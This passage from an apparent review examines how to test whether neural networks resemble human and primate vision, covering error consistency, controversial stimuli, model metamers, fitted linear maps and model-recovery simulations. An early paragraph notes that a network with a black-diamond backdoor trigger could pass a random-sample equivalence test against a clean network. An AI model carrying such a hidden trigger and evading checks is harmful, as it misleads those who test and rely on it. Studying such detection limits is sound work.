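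The restriction to polynomial networks excludes most models in use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues believe that no practical measure meets all three of their requirements for current networks, though they cite evidence that polynomial versions perform comparably. The measure does not apply to the standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models, which Truong (2026) uses in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but uses one to answer a different question, whether two networks will respond alike when someone disturbs their training and then lets it continue.

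If a network computes a polynomial of known degree, a purely behavioural test could in principle determine the function completely, because the polynomial has a finite number of coefficients and enough exact outputs determine them all. For one layer of this type and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about 4.7 million well-chosen images would be enough. No comparable limit is known for human judgements, and researchers cannot read the weights in a person's brain.

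Without such knowledge, a finite test supports a statistical claim about the kind of inputs the experimenter sampled. If two systems agree on 3,000 inputs drawn at random, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in a thousand inputs of that kind. The network with the backdoor could pass such a test against a clean network that gives the same answers on ordinary photographs, because photographs of house numbers rarely have a black diamond in the corner.

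## Choosing tasks and stimuli that separate the candidates

Ordinary photographs can fail to separate rival accounts of human vision, just as they failed to expose the backdoor. If two accounts predict the same response to every item, testing more participants will not show which is right. If two networks give the same label to 950 of 1,000 photographs, only the other 50 can affect the difference between their scores as predictors of human answers, so the scores can differ by at most five percentage points. A researcher can improve such a test by measuring behaviour in more detail or by choosing items on which the accounts disagree.

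### From accuracy to single images

Comparing accuracy rules out the fewest accounts, because it excludes only systems that can't do the task about as well as people. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, point out that a large enough network with enough training data can approximate any continuous function. They add that simple tasks have especially many solutions, so success at one reveals little about the strategy behind it. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, want models to predict people's confusions and errors in addition to their accuracy, ideally for each stimulus.

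Confusions between classes are a stricter test than accuracy. A network might be as accurate as people but mistake camels for tables, while people mistake them for dogs. However, a table of confusions averages over many images of each object. Suppose people always recognise one picture of a dog but recognise another only 60 per cent of the time, and a network does the reverse. Both score 80 per cent on dogs, so the average does not show that they find different pictures harder.

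Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues found in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (2018) that this averaging had hidden a mismatch. They made 2,400 images of 24 objects, each showing one object at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated background. In ordinary photographs the background is often related to the object, so a network could name a boat by recognising the water. They tested 1,472 people and five macaque monkeys, who saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. They also trained a new final classifier for each network on the activations of its penultimate layer.

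For each measure, they correlated a system's pattern of scores with the human pattern and corrected for noise:

$$\tilde\rho(m,h) = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}$$

Here $\rho(m,h)$ is the correlation between the model and people, $\rho(m,m)$ is the correlation between two halves of the model's data, and $\rho(h,h)$ is the correlation between two halves of the human data. A perfect copy of the pooled human participants would score 1 on average. For the two image measures below, the researchers first subtracted the average for each object, leaving only the differences between images of the same object.

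| What the measure scores | Number of values | Networks | Monkeys | A separate group of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each object against all others | 24 | In or very near the primate range | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Each pair of objects | 276 | Above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Each image against all other objects | 240 | 0.62 (Inception-v3) | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Each image against each other object | 5,520 | 0.53 (Inception-v3) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

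The object measures ruled out some models. A model that compared raw pixels scored only about 0.4 on both, and a model of the first visual area of the cortex scored 0.67 and 0.57. But only the image measures could distinguish the networks from primates. On those, even Inception-v3, the network that agreed best with people, agreed with them clearly less than the monkeys did.

Rajalingham and colleagues then tried to bring Inception-v3 closer to human behaviour. They gave it input sampled like the retina's, changed the final classifier, and retrained the network on images like those in the test. None of these changes significantly improved the match. When they removed the part of each network's scores that human scores could predict, two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starts shared 79 per cent of the explainable variance that remained. Networks of different designs shared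 70 per cent, but Inception-v3 and the monkeys shared only 39 per cent. The networks largely had the same peculiarities, so testing more networks of that type would have given a false impression of independent evidence.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, used mismatches of this kind to test whether the brain needs recurrent connections to recognise objects in some images. If it does, primates should do better on those images than networks without such connections. They found hundreds of these "challenge" images, on which primates did better, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys. Activity there was sufficient to identify the object about 30 milliseconds later for challenge images than for control images. The researchers used the behavioural gap to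 choose the images, but they needed the timing of the brain activity to make recurrence a plausible explanation.

### Error consistency

Comparing image by image has a complication. Two very accurate observers will agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with error consistency, which applies an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to whether each response is right or wrong:

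$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, independent observers would agree on a share $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

Two observers who are each 90 per cent correct have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. On 1,000 images, each makes 100 errors, and κ depends on how many of those errors fall on the same images.

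| Images both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

An agreement of 83 per cent may sound high, but it is barely above chance for observers this accurate.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks and with CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its developers had presented as the best current model of the primate visual pathway. Each image in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, κ between two people averaged 0.331. κ with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 for CORnet-S. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, even though only CORnet-S is recurrent.

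Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They aren't always necessary, though, because two people who use the same strategy and err only through random lapses of attention will make independent errors, giving a κ of zero. A low κ between a network and people is therefore evidence of different strategies only if κ between people is much higher, as it was here.

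Accuracy also affects κ despite the correction. If one observer is 90 per cent correct and the other 60 per cent, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even when the better observer errs only on images that the worse one also gets wrong. If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other does. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that many earlier comparisons paired people with networks of very different accuracy. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ has a higher upper limit.

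Klein and colleagues also interpret κ using a model in which the second observer sometimes copies whether the first was right or wrong, and otherwise responds independently. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals the probability of copying. If their accuracies differ, κ still equals that probability provided that the copied observer is right exactly half the time. If people were the copied observer and met this condition, κ would be directly comparable across networks of different accuracy.

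### How precise the scores are

A small test makes κ very unstable. Geirhos and colleagues used 160 line drawings in one experiment. Two observers who were each 90 per cent correct on that many images would each make 16 errors. One more shared error, with the totals unchanged, would raise κ by 0.07. That increase is as large as ResNet-50's κ in the shape and texture experiment.

Klein and colleagues estimated the score's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of trials at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score. In their simulations, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. That is roughly the gap between people and machines in a widely used 2021 benchmark, which tested 52 networks on distorted photographs. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy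 of around 75 per cent, and no higher than 90 per cent.

When they reanalysed the benchmark itself, they still found its main result, that people agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people. The ranking of networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The average rank correlation between the original order and the bootstrapped ones was 0.88, which means that about 94 per cent of pairs of networks kept their order. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to primate behaviour, any of the top ten networks on this measure except the leader could have been second. Showing that one network is more human-like than another therefore takes much more data than showing that neither matches people.

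### Where networks stood in 2026

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the 2021 images and sorted them by how hard people found them. Earlier studies had often compared distortions by their settings, such as the strength of a blur, but equal settings don't make different distortions equally difficult. Xu and colleagues instead define the difficulty of a condition as

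$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, after a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The denominator $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. Suppose average accuracy falls from 95 to 75 per cent, which is a fall from 2.9 to 1.1 in logits. If the standard deviation is 0.6, Δ is −3.

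Xu and colleagues clustered these scores into four levels of difficulty and left the hardest out of the comparison with networks, because people were guessing at that level. The order of the networks changed between the two middle levels. The errors of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were more human-like than those of vision transformers on moderately difficult images but less human-like on very difficult ones. Networks trained on both images and text did well at both levels, but none came close to the agreement among people.

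Xu and colleagues also measured whether two observers who both get an image wrong give the same wrong answer. On moderately difficult images, several networks came close to people on this measure. With reduced contrast, people and networks tended to fail on the same images but gave different wrong answers, so the two measures can give different results. This pattern fits the idea that low contrast removes information that both need, but not the idea that it misleads both in the same way.

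These results are limited because only four people saw each distorted condition, and the networks that combined images and text were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are years older than the leading systems of 2026. Networks have also been getting more accurate, and studies disagree about whether accuracy makes them more like primates. Rajalingham and colleagues found a strong positive relationship across designs at the level of single images (r = 0.97). Geirhos and colleagues found no relationship for line drawings or for images with conflicting shape and texture, but a positive one for silhouettes.

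Qian, Geisler and Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found the opposite trend with brain recordings. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they computed how strongly each image's activity favoured one category over the other, then correlated these values between systems. Two monkeys scored 0.57 with each other, while 43 networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation −0.70). Qian and colleagues prefer this method to error consistency because error consistency is sensitive to accuracy and to the choice of decoder. But their method assumes an optimal linear readout, so it does not directly test what the monkeys would have chosen.

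### Similarity and generalisation

Errors are informative only on images that a person or network gets wrong. Similarity judgements also cover images that are always named correctly, and 240 images that yield 240 names in a naming task form 28,680 pairs to compare. Similarity judgements can therefore rule out a network that names every object correctly but groups the objects differently from people. Error measures are still needed, because two systems could agree about similarity but fail on different blurred images.

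Generalisation tests are more demanding, because an account must predict responses in conditions nobody tuned it for. A network that relies on texture may do as well as people on photographs, then fail on silhouettes. The outcome depends heavily on which new conditions are chosen. *Can deep neural networks rival human ability to generalize* (2018) reports that networks often matched or exceeded people on shuffled, blurred and otherwise altered images, even without training on such images. Yet Storrs and Kriegeskorte cite evidence from the same year that networks coped far worse than people with image noise. Neither result supports a general claim about whether networks or people generalise better.

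Failures to generalise can distinguish between accounts that explain the successes equally well. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort images into two groups and then sorted new ones. The monkeys could generalise a distinction between indoor and outdoor scenes, or between large and small objects, but not one between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people did well. Across all the tasks, monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, and people most like networks trained to match images with language. If the tests had covered only scenes and sizes, visual structure alone might have seemed enough to explain how both species sorted the images. The difference fits the view that people also draw on cultural knowledge, although it doesn't show that they store that knowledge the way networks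 trained with language do.

### Images that make two models disagree

A researcher can make images that separate two models instead of relying on photographs that may not. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte developed this method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019). It starts with random noise and alters the pixels step by step until the models disagree, for example until one is confident that the image is a 3 and the other that it is a 7. People then judge the image. They can't agree with both models, so their response must count against at least one.

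Controversial stimuli extend the idea of an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Researchers need to know the correct answer to call the network's answer a mistake, but they don't need one for controversial stimuli because they compare each model's prediction with what people report. An earlier method, MAD competition, alters an image so that one model's response changes while the other's stays fixed. If people notice a large change, the model with the fixed response doesn't capture something that matters to them.

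In the version published in 2020, Golan and colleagues tested models of handwritten digits and of small photographs. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present. The models that best predicted these ratings had learned something about how images are distributed, rather than only how to assign labels. No model fully explained the ratings. The results are useful evidence against models that were hard to distinguish using ordinary test images.

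The method guarantees that at least one of the two models is wrong about each image, but both are wrong if people see an 8 or nothing at all. A model may also predict people's responses better than one rival and worse than another, so the researcher has to make images for every pair of candidates. Because the images can be very strange, a model that fails on them may still predict people's responses to ordinary photographs well, in which case the failure limits the claim to ordinary photographs but does not refute it.

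### Images that one model cannot tell apart

Model metamers test a single model. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks that process images or sounds:

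1. They chose a natural stimulus $x$ and one stage of the network, and recorded the activations $f(x)$.
2. They started from noise and adjusted it until its activations at that stage closely matched $f(x)$. The result is the metamer $x'$.
3. They checked that the network still put $x'$ in the same class as $x$.
4. They asked people to identify $x'$.

Metamers generated from a network's late stages were often completely unrecognisable to people. Changes to training made them more recognisable, but people still recognised them less well than the network did. Other networks also tended to struggle with the metamers that people could not recognise, so the gap came largely from peculiarities of the network that generated them. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its metamers more recognisable, but its degree of resistance did not predict how recognisable they were.

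This test leaves much less doubt than usual about whether a mismatch comes from the representation or the readout, because no readout can separate two stimuli with the same representation. If people recognise $x$ but not $x'$, they must be using a distinction that the network has lost by that stage.

In the adding example, network C has the same hidden activity for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two stimuli are metamers for it. If a person can tell them apart, C's hidden layer can't be that person's representation. Networks A and B remain candidates, because their hidden units distinguish the two stimuli even though their outputs don't.

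The argument holds exactly only if the activations match exactly. In practice the match is approximate, and a sensitive readout might use the small difference that remains. Recognisable metamers show that a network hasn't discarded what people need to recognise an image, but it may still keep a great deal that people discard. For example, a network that copied every pixel would pass the test perfectly, because its only metamer would be the original image, but it wouldn't represent anything as people do.

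### Benchmarks or controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that much of this field relies on the wrong kind of test. Bowers summarised the argument in a 2023 Brain Inspired interview, *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers*. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Bowers objects that a good prediction can rest on a confound. Cats differ from aeroplanes in both shape and texture, so a network that represents only texture could predict the activity of a brain that represents shape.

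Bowers's favourite example is an experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues put the texture of an elephant on the shape of a cat. People see a cat, but the standard networks of the time tended to go by the texture. According to Bowers, the highest-ranked networks in Brain-Score also relied on texture, and no prediction score could have revealed it. He adds that researchers can learn from an experiment what to fix. After the texture result, they knew to try training that made shape more useful, whereas they can't tell what improved when a network's score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Bowers accepts that some very large networks now rely more on shape, but he regards this as a first step, since psychologists know much more about human shape perception than the fact that shape matters.

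The article drew many published replies. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues objected that Bowers and his co-authors had offered no better model, and described work to add new comparisons with people to Brain-Score. Bradley Love and Robert Mok warned against judging small models by a checklist of laboratory findings, because such models may be unable to do the task they are meant to explain. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of particular networks is a normal part of progress. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Geirhos wanted models that both predict and explain, without sacrificing either.

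Bowers is right about the limits of prediction scores. Researchers have used images with conflicting shape and texture both to score models and to run a controlled experiment. The error consistency of 0.068 shows that ResNet-50 and people fail on different images, but not why. The experiment suggests a reason, because the researchers varied shape and texture independently and could see which one determined the answer.

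The replies are most convincing about scope. An experiment can rule out only the confounds that someone thought to vary, and a network that passes it may still fail elsewhere. Controlled experiments can also be part of a benchmark if their results are reported separately. Averaging a texture test with 50 others hides the failure that the test was meant to reveal.

### Fair conditions

Differences between human and network behaviour can mislead, just as matches can. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Chaz Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system can do from what it does under particular test conditions, and those conditions often differ between people and machines. For example, a network may receive every pixel of an image at full resolution, while a person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. A person can also answer freely, while a network must choose from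 a fixed list of labels.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. His work with Zhenglong Zhou takes the second approach. Some adversarial images look like meaningless patterns to people, yet networks confidently label them as objects. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels, they picked the network's label more often than chance. Asking people to name the images freely would have made the gap between people and networks look larger than it is. However, people who guess which label a machine would give may not see the object themselves, so the result reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

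Several of the studies above took such precautions. Geirhos and colleagues showed people images for a fifth of a second and mapped the networks' 1,000 labels onto the 16 categories that people could choose from. Rajalingham and colleagues gave one network retina-like input, but this did not reduce the mismatch, so the way the image was sampled is unlikely to be the cause.

Researchers can also measure how much a difference in conditions matters. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* compares new data from marmosets with older data from macaques on the same images. Macaques resembled people slightly more (r = 0.77 against 0.73), but the two experiments had organised their trials differently. People had taken both versions, and their image-by-image scores correlated at 0.90. Since the change in procedure had little effect on people, it is unlikely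 to explain any difference between the species. A study comparing people with a network could likewise test people under two sets of instructions or viewing times.

### Recognising a poor set of stimuli

Some problems with a task are visible in the human data. There are too few errors to compare if nearly everyone answers correctly, and the errors have no pattern to match if people are guessing. In the distorted photographs that Xu and colleagues analysed, human accuracy was not significantly above chance in 11 of the 65 conditions. Including such conditions in an average brings the networks' scores closer together and makes real differences harder to see.

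Other faults show up in the models' scores. Storrs and Kriegeskorte advise including simple control models, since even trivial ones explain some brain activity. If a pixel comparison or an untrained network does nearly as well as the serious candidates, the stimuli probably differ in a crude property, such as brightness or outline, that is enough to predict the responses. If a ranking reverses when the analyst leaves out one type of image, it depends on the mixture of images and should not be presented as a ranking of the networks in general.

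The most serious fault is easiest to find before anyone collects data. The researcher can run every candidate on the proposed stimuli and correlate their predictions. They can also simulate responses from each candidate and check whether the analysis would identify the one that produced them. For the nine animals and nine ordinary objects, the animacy and appearance models predict exactly the same similarities, a correlation of 1. Adding the nine look-alikes, such as the cow-shaped mug, lowers the correlation to 0.07.

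## Fitting a network to human responses and checking the fit

Photographs that separate two networks may no longer do so once a researcher fits both to human responses. Researchers fit networks because a layer can contain the information behind people's judgements but give it the wrong weight. In the toy layer, tripling one unit changed the odd one out, and a researcher could learn from people's choices to divide that unit by three. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this idea to whole layers, using a method they call linear probing. They learned a matrix, which is a fitted linear map, from human odd-one-out choices and applied it to a network's activations before computing similarities.

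### What a fitted map can change

Let $X$ hold a layer's activations, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. The map $W$ turns $X$ into $XW$, and the similarities are the dot products between the new rows:

$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T} = XWW^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}$$

In the toy layer with its second unit tripled, the dot products are 43 for cat and dog, 85 for dog and candelabra, and 31 for cat and candelabra, so the cat is the odd one out. If $W$ divides the second unit by three, the dot products become 19, 13 and 7, and the candelabra is the odd one out.

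To find $W$, the researcher turns the similarities into choice probabilities with the softmax formula and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(r_i) + \lambda R(W)$$

where $r_i$ is the choice a person made on trial $i$. The first term falls as the human choices become more probable. The second is a penalty that grows as $W$ moves away from some default, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The shape of $W$ determines how much the fit can change. These are the counts for a layer with 512 units:

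| Form of $W$ | Numbers to fit | Numbers that affect $S$ | What the map can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Diagonal | 512 | 512 | Strengthen or weaken each unit |
| 512 × 10 | 5,120 | 5,075 | Mix the units into ten new features |
| Full, 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 131,328 | Mix the units in any linear way |

With a full map, $S$ depends on $W$ only through $WW^{\mathsf T}$. That matrix is symmetric, so the 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 entries on and above its diagonal determine the rest. Choices of $W$ that give the same $WW^{\mathsf T}$ differ only by a rotation of the new features, which leaves every similarity the same. Very different matrices can therefore make identical predictions, and a single entry of $W$ has no meaning by itself.

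Many layers are much larger. A full map for VGG-19's 4,096 units has 16.8 million numbers, of which 8.4 million affect $S$, but the THINGS photographs have only 1.7 million pairwise similarities.

### Why fitting the training images proves little

If a layer has at least as many units as there are training photographs, and the photographs' activation vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of similarities between the photographs there is a $W$ that reproduces it.

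1. Choose any table of target similarities, $S^*$. An odd-one-out choice never compares a photograph with itself, so we can raise the diagonal entries freely. If we raise them enough, $S^*$ equals $BB^{\mathsf T}$ for some square matrix $B$.
2. Because the activations are linearly independent, there is a matrix $X^+$ for which $XX^+$ is the identity matrix. Applying it gives each photograph a feature of its own, with a value of 1 for that photograph and 0 for the others.
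3. Let $W = X^+B$. Then $XW = B$, so $S = S^*$.

The argument assumes only that the network's activations are independent, so it holds even if the target is a table of random numbers. When two large layers both fit the training images well, those fits are therefore almost no evidence of which layer is more like people.

Researchers therefore test the map on photographs that they did not use to fit it. Holding out triplets isn't enough, because the same photograph appears in many triplets and $W$ could still have memorised it. Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into separate training and test sets, so every photograph in a test triplet was new to the map.

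Testing on held-out photographs can detect whether a fitted map has memorised its training examples, but not whether the layer's geometry was human-like before the map was applied. For example, one map makes the geometries of adding networks A and B identical on every input, so no held-out test would detect that they originally differed. Success on new photographs therefore shows only that a linear map can extract the information behind people's choices from the layer.

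### How fitting changes the ranking

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to the THINGS choices with maps of different shapes and tested them on new photographs. The table gives the percentage of human choices that some of the networks predicted, with averages over all 20.

| Network and training | No map | Diagonal | 30 columns | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ResNet-50, images with text | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
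| ViT-L/16, classification | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| VGG-19, classification | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| SimCLR-L, images without labels | 38.8 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, classification | 36.9 | 39.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 55.7 | 55.5 |

Fitting raised every network's score and narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 16.8 points without a map to 8.9 points with a full one. It also changed the ranking. ViT-L/16 led by almost six points without a map, but even a diagonal map brought CLIP ResNet-50 level with it. SimCLR-L rose from 17th to fifth, while VGG-19 fell from third to 11th. With a full map, no network was significantly better than all the others.

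A full map was also unnecessary for prediction. Avitan and Golan report that accuracy rose from a diagonal map to one with ten columns, and rose again with a full map, but 30 columns did as well as the full map. For a layer of 512 units, a 30-column map has 15,360 numbers, while a full map has 262,144.

### Would the right network win?

Nobody knows which network is most like people, so researchers can't check the ranking on human data. They can instead generate artificial data from a known network and see whether the analysis ranks that network first. Avitan and Golan used this method, called model recovery, to test the fitted maps.

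Avitan and Golan used a full map to fit each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then used the fitted networks in place of people. To make the networks' choices as variable as human ones, they used 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. They predicted each person's answer from the most common answer among the others and were right 67.8 per cent of the time. They then adjusted each network's temperature until the probability of its most likely answer averaged 0.678 over the same triplets.

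Each simulation then had four steps:

1. One fitted network generated the data. For each of a new set of random triplets, the researchers drew a single response from the network's probabilities, just as a single person usually judges each triplet in the real experiment.
2. They discarded the map that had produced the data and fitted all 20 networks to the artificial responses from scratch, including the one that had generated them.
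3. They chose the strength of each network's penalty on one set of photographs and measured its accuracy on another, then repeated this so that every photograph served once as a test item.
4. They counted the simulation as a success if the network that had generated the data predicted it best.

They ran this 30 times for each network, for a total of 600 simulations at each amount of data. Random guessing would pick the right network 5 per cent of the time. With thousands of triplets, they identified the right network in under 20 per cent of simulations. With 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, they did so in under 50 per cent, and with 4.2 million, in under 80 per cent.

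These failures occurred even though the right answer was always among the candidates and the artificial participants chose in the way the analysis assumed. Real experiments may not meet either condition.

### Three checks on the result

The networks with more units had larger maps, so they might have fit best because they were more flexible. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations using only the 500 largest principal components of each layer, so that every network had a 500-by-500 map, but recovery did not improve.

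Adding ten networks, most of them trained on images with text, brought the number of candidates to 30, and recovery levelled off at about 70 per cent. A larger set is harder for any method, so the drop is not surprising, but it means that a recovery rate applies only to the candidates in the simulation.

A researcher might only need to know whether human choices are more like those of networks trained with labels, without labels or with text, not which exact network they match best. Avitan and Golan grouped the 30 networks in this way and counted any winner from the right group as a success. Recovery still reached only 73.7 per cent with 4.2 million triplets. Grouping the networks by architecture, as convolutional networks or vision transformers, gave 70.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So even the broad claim that people are more like one type of network needs its own recovery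 test.

### Why the wrong network wins

The errors were systematic, with CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly scoring highest on data that other networks had generated. Four networks ranked worse than second on average on their own data. CLIP ResNet-50 also scored highest on the real human choices with a full map, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the same analysis often ranks it first when another network generated the data.

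To measure how much fitting changed each network's geometry, Avitan and Golan correlated its table of distances before fitting with the one after, and subtracted the correlation from 1. The change was only 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 but 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. All the networks moved towards the geometry of VICE, a model fitted directly to the human choices, and networks that began with quite different geometries became much more alike.

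They then looked for features of the networks that predicted how clearly the right network beat each rival. The right network did worse if fitting had changed it a lot, and better if fitting had changed the rival a lot. It also did worse if its fitted representation had a high effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary substantially. If ten directions had equal variance and the rest had none, the effective dimensionality would be 10. It was 16 for the fitted CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7, one of the networks that the analysis often failed to recover.

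A plausible explanation is that a network far from the human geometry has to relearn a complicated map from noisy choices while the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point, whereas a rival that is already close needs only a small change. If so, the right network could overtake its rival given enough data to learn the map properly.

More triplets may not be enough if they show the same photographs. Each fit used about 990 training photographs, and 17 of the 20 networks had more units than that. For those networks, some directions in the layer had no training data, however many triplets people judged. This can't fully explain the poor recovery, because recovery was no better in the test with 500 components, which removed the problem.

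The evidence about causes is fairly weak. It consists of associations across 20 networks, and when Avitan and Golan replaced effective dimensionality with another measure of dimension, that measure did not predict recovery. The movement of the geometry predicted recovery in both analyses.

### Prediction against identification

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with smaller maps and with no map. More flexible maps predicted human choices better but made it harder to recover the right network. A researcher who chose an analysis by its predictive accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that is worst at distinguishing networks.

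An analysis without a map might not find the network most like people. In each simulation, the network that generated the data had the same type of map as the candidates, so the unfitted analysis was tested only on data from unfitted networks, where it did well. If people's choices come from a reweighted version of a network's features, an unfitted comparison may favour whichever network is closest to human geometry before any reweighting. Generating data with a full map and analysing it without one would test this.

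Avitan and Golan state several limits of their study. They studied one behavioural task, so their recovery rates may not apply to brain recordings, which give many continuous values instead of a single choice. The rates also depend on which networks they compared, although they expect the general problem to affect other sets of similar size and to be worse for larger ones. Most importantly, no candidate in a real study is the true human representation, so a good recovery rate is necessary but not sufficient.

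The calibration is also limited because it treats all disagreement between people as noise around a single set of similarities. If people judge similarity differently, each real participant might be more consistent than an artificial one, but the group might be harder to describe with one map.

### How to run a recovery test

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends model recovery for any study that compares models of behaviour. The procedure can also be applied to comparisons between networks and people.

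1. **Candidates.** List every network that the study will compare, and add simple controls. The set should include a serious version of each competing hypothesis, because the winner will only be the best of those on the list.
2. **Noise.** Fit each candidate to existing human data and adjust its randomness until its choices are as variable as people's. This requires some items that many people have judged. Without any human data, use values from earlier studies and try a wide range.
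3. **Simulation.** Generate responses from each candidate to the planned stimuli, with the planned number of trials.
4. **Refitting.** Analyse the artificial responses exactly as the real ones, starting every fit from scratch. If the real analysis chooses a layer or a penalty for each network, the simulated one must do so too.
5. **Confusion matrix.** Repeat the simulation many times, and count how often each candidate wins on data from each of the others.
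6. **Decision.** Decide before seeing the real results how reliable a win must be to support a claim. If the simulations fall short, change the design or make a weaker claim.

For the third step, *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy* offers a rough guide to the number of trials. It simulates noisy judgements about $n$ stimuli that vary along $d$ dimensions and uses between $2dn\ln n$ and $8dn\ln n$ triplets. For 100 photographs and five dimensions, that is about 4,600 to 18,400 triplets. These numbers are for estimating the positions of the stimuli. Telling 20 flexible networks apart may take far more, and only the recovery simulation can show how many.

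The following invented example shows how to read a confusion matrix. Networks P, Q and R each generated 100 sets of data.

| Data from | P wins | Q wins | R wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| R | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The analysis recovers P 90 per cent of the time and Q only 55 per cent. P won 160 times in the simulations, but only 90 of those data sets came from P, so if P wins on the real data, the chance that P is the source is 56 per cent. Q won 60 times, and 55 of those data sets came from Q, so if Q wins on the real data, the chance that Q is the source is 92 per cent. Both calculations assume that the three networks were equally likely to begin with and that one of them is the source.

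Wilson and Collins found the same pattern in simulations of people choosing repeatedly between two options with different chances of reward. When the data came from a model that responded at random, the analysis always identified that model, but whenever it selected that model, the probability that the selection was correct was only 54 per cent. The analysis identified the most complex of the five models just 30 per cent of the time, but selecting that model was correct with 97 per cent probability. The models were much easier to tell apart when the simulated choices were less noisy, so the simulated choices need to be as noisy as those of real participants.

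A poor confusion matrix can result from a bug in the code, too few trials in the experiment, or a comparison that penalises complex models in the wrong way. Running the test before collecting data leaves time to find the cause.

### When the true model is missing

A recovery test is more realistic if the researcher leaves the network that generated the data out of the candidates and checks whether the winner at least resembles it. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work in which Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung did this with noiseless activations. CKA ranked the right architecture first when it was among the candidates, but did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers when it was missing. Linear regression was somewhat less likely to pick the wrong family in that case.

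Another response is to search for new candidates. In *auto-psych* (2026), automated agents propose psychological models and design experiments to test them. When the researchers removed one known model from the starting set and simulated data from it, the agents' best model consistently matched the missing one better than any model left in the starting set. This is encouraging for simple models of behaviour, but it doesn't show that agents could find the right representation among networks with thousands of units.

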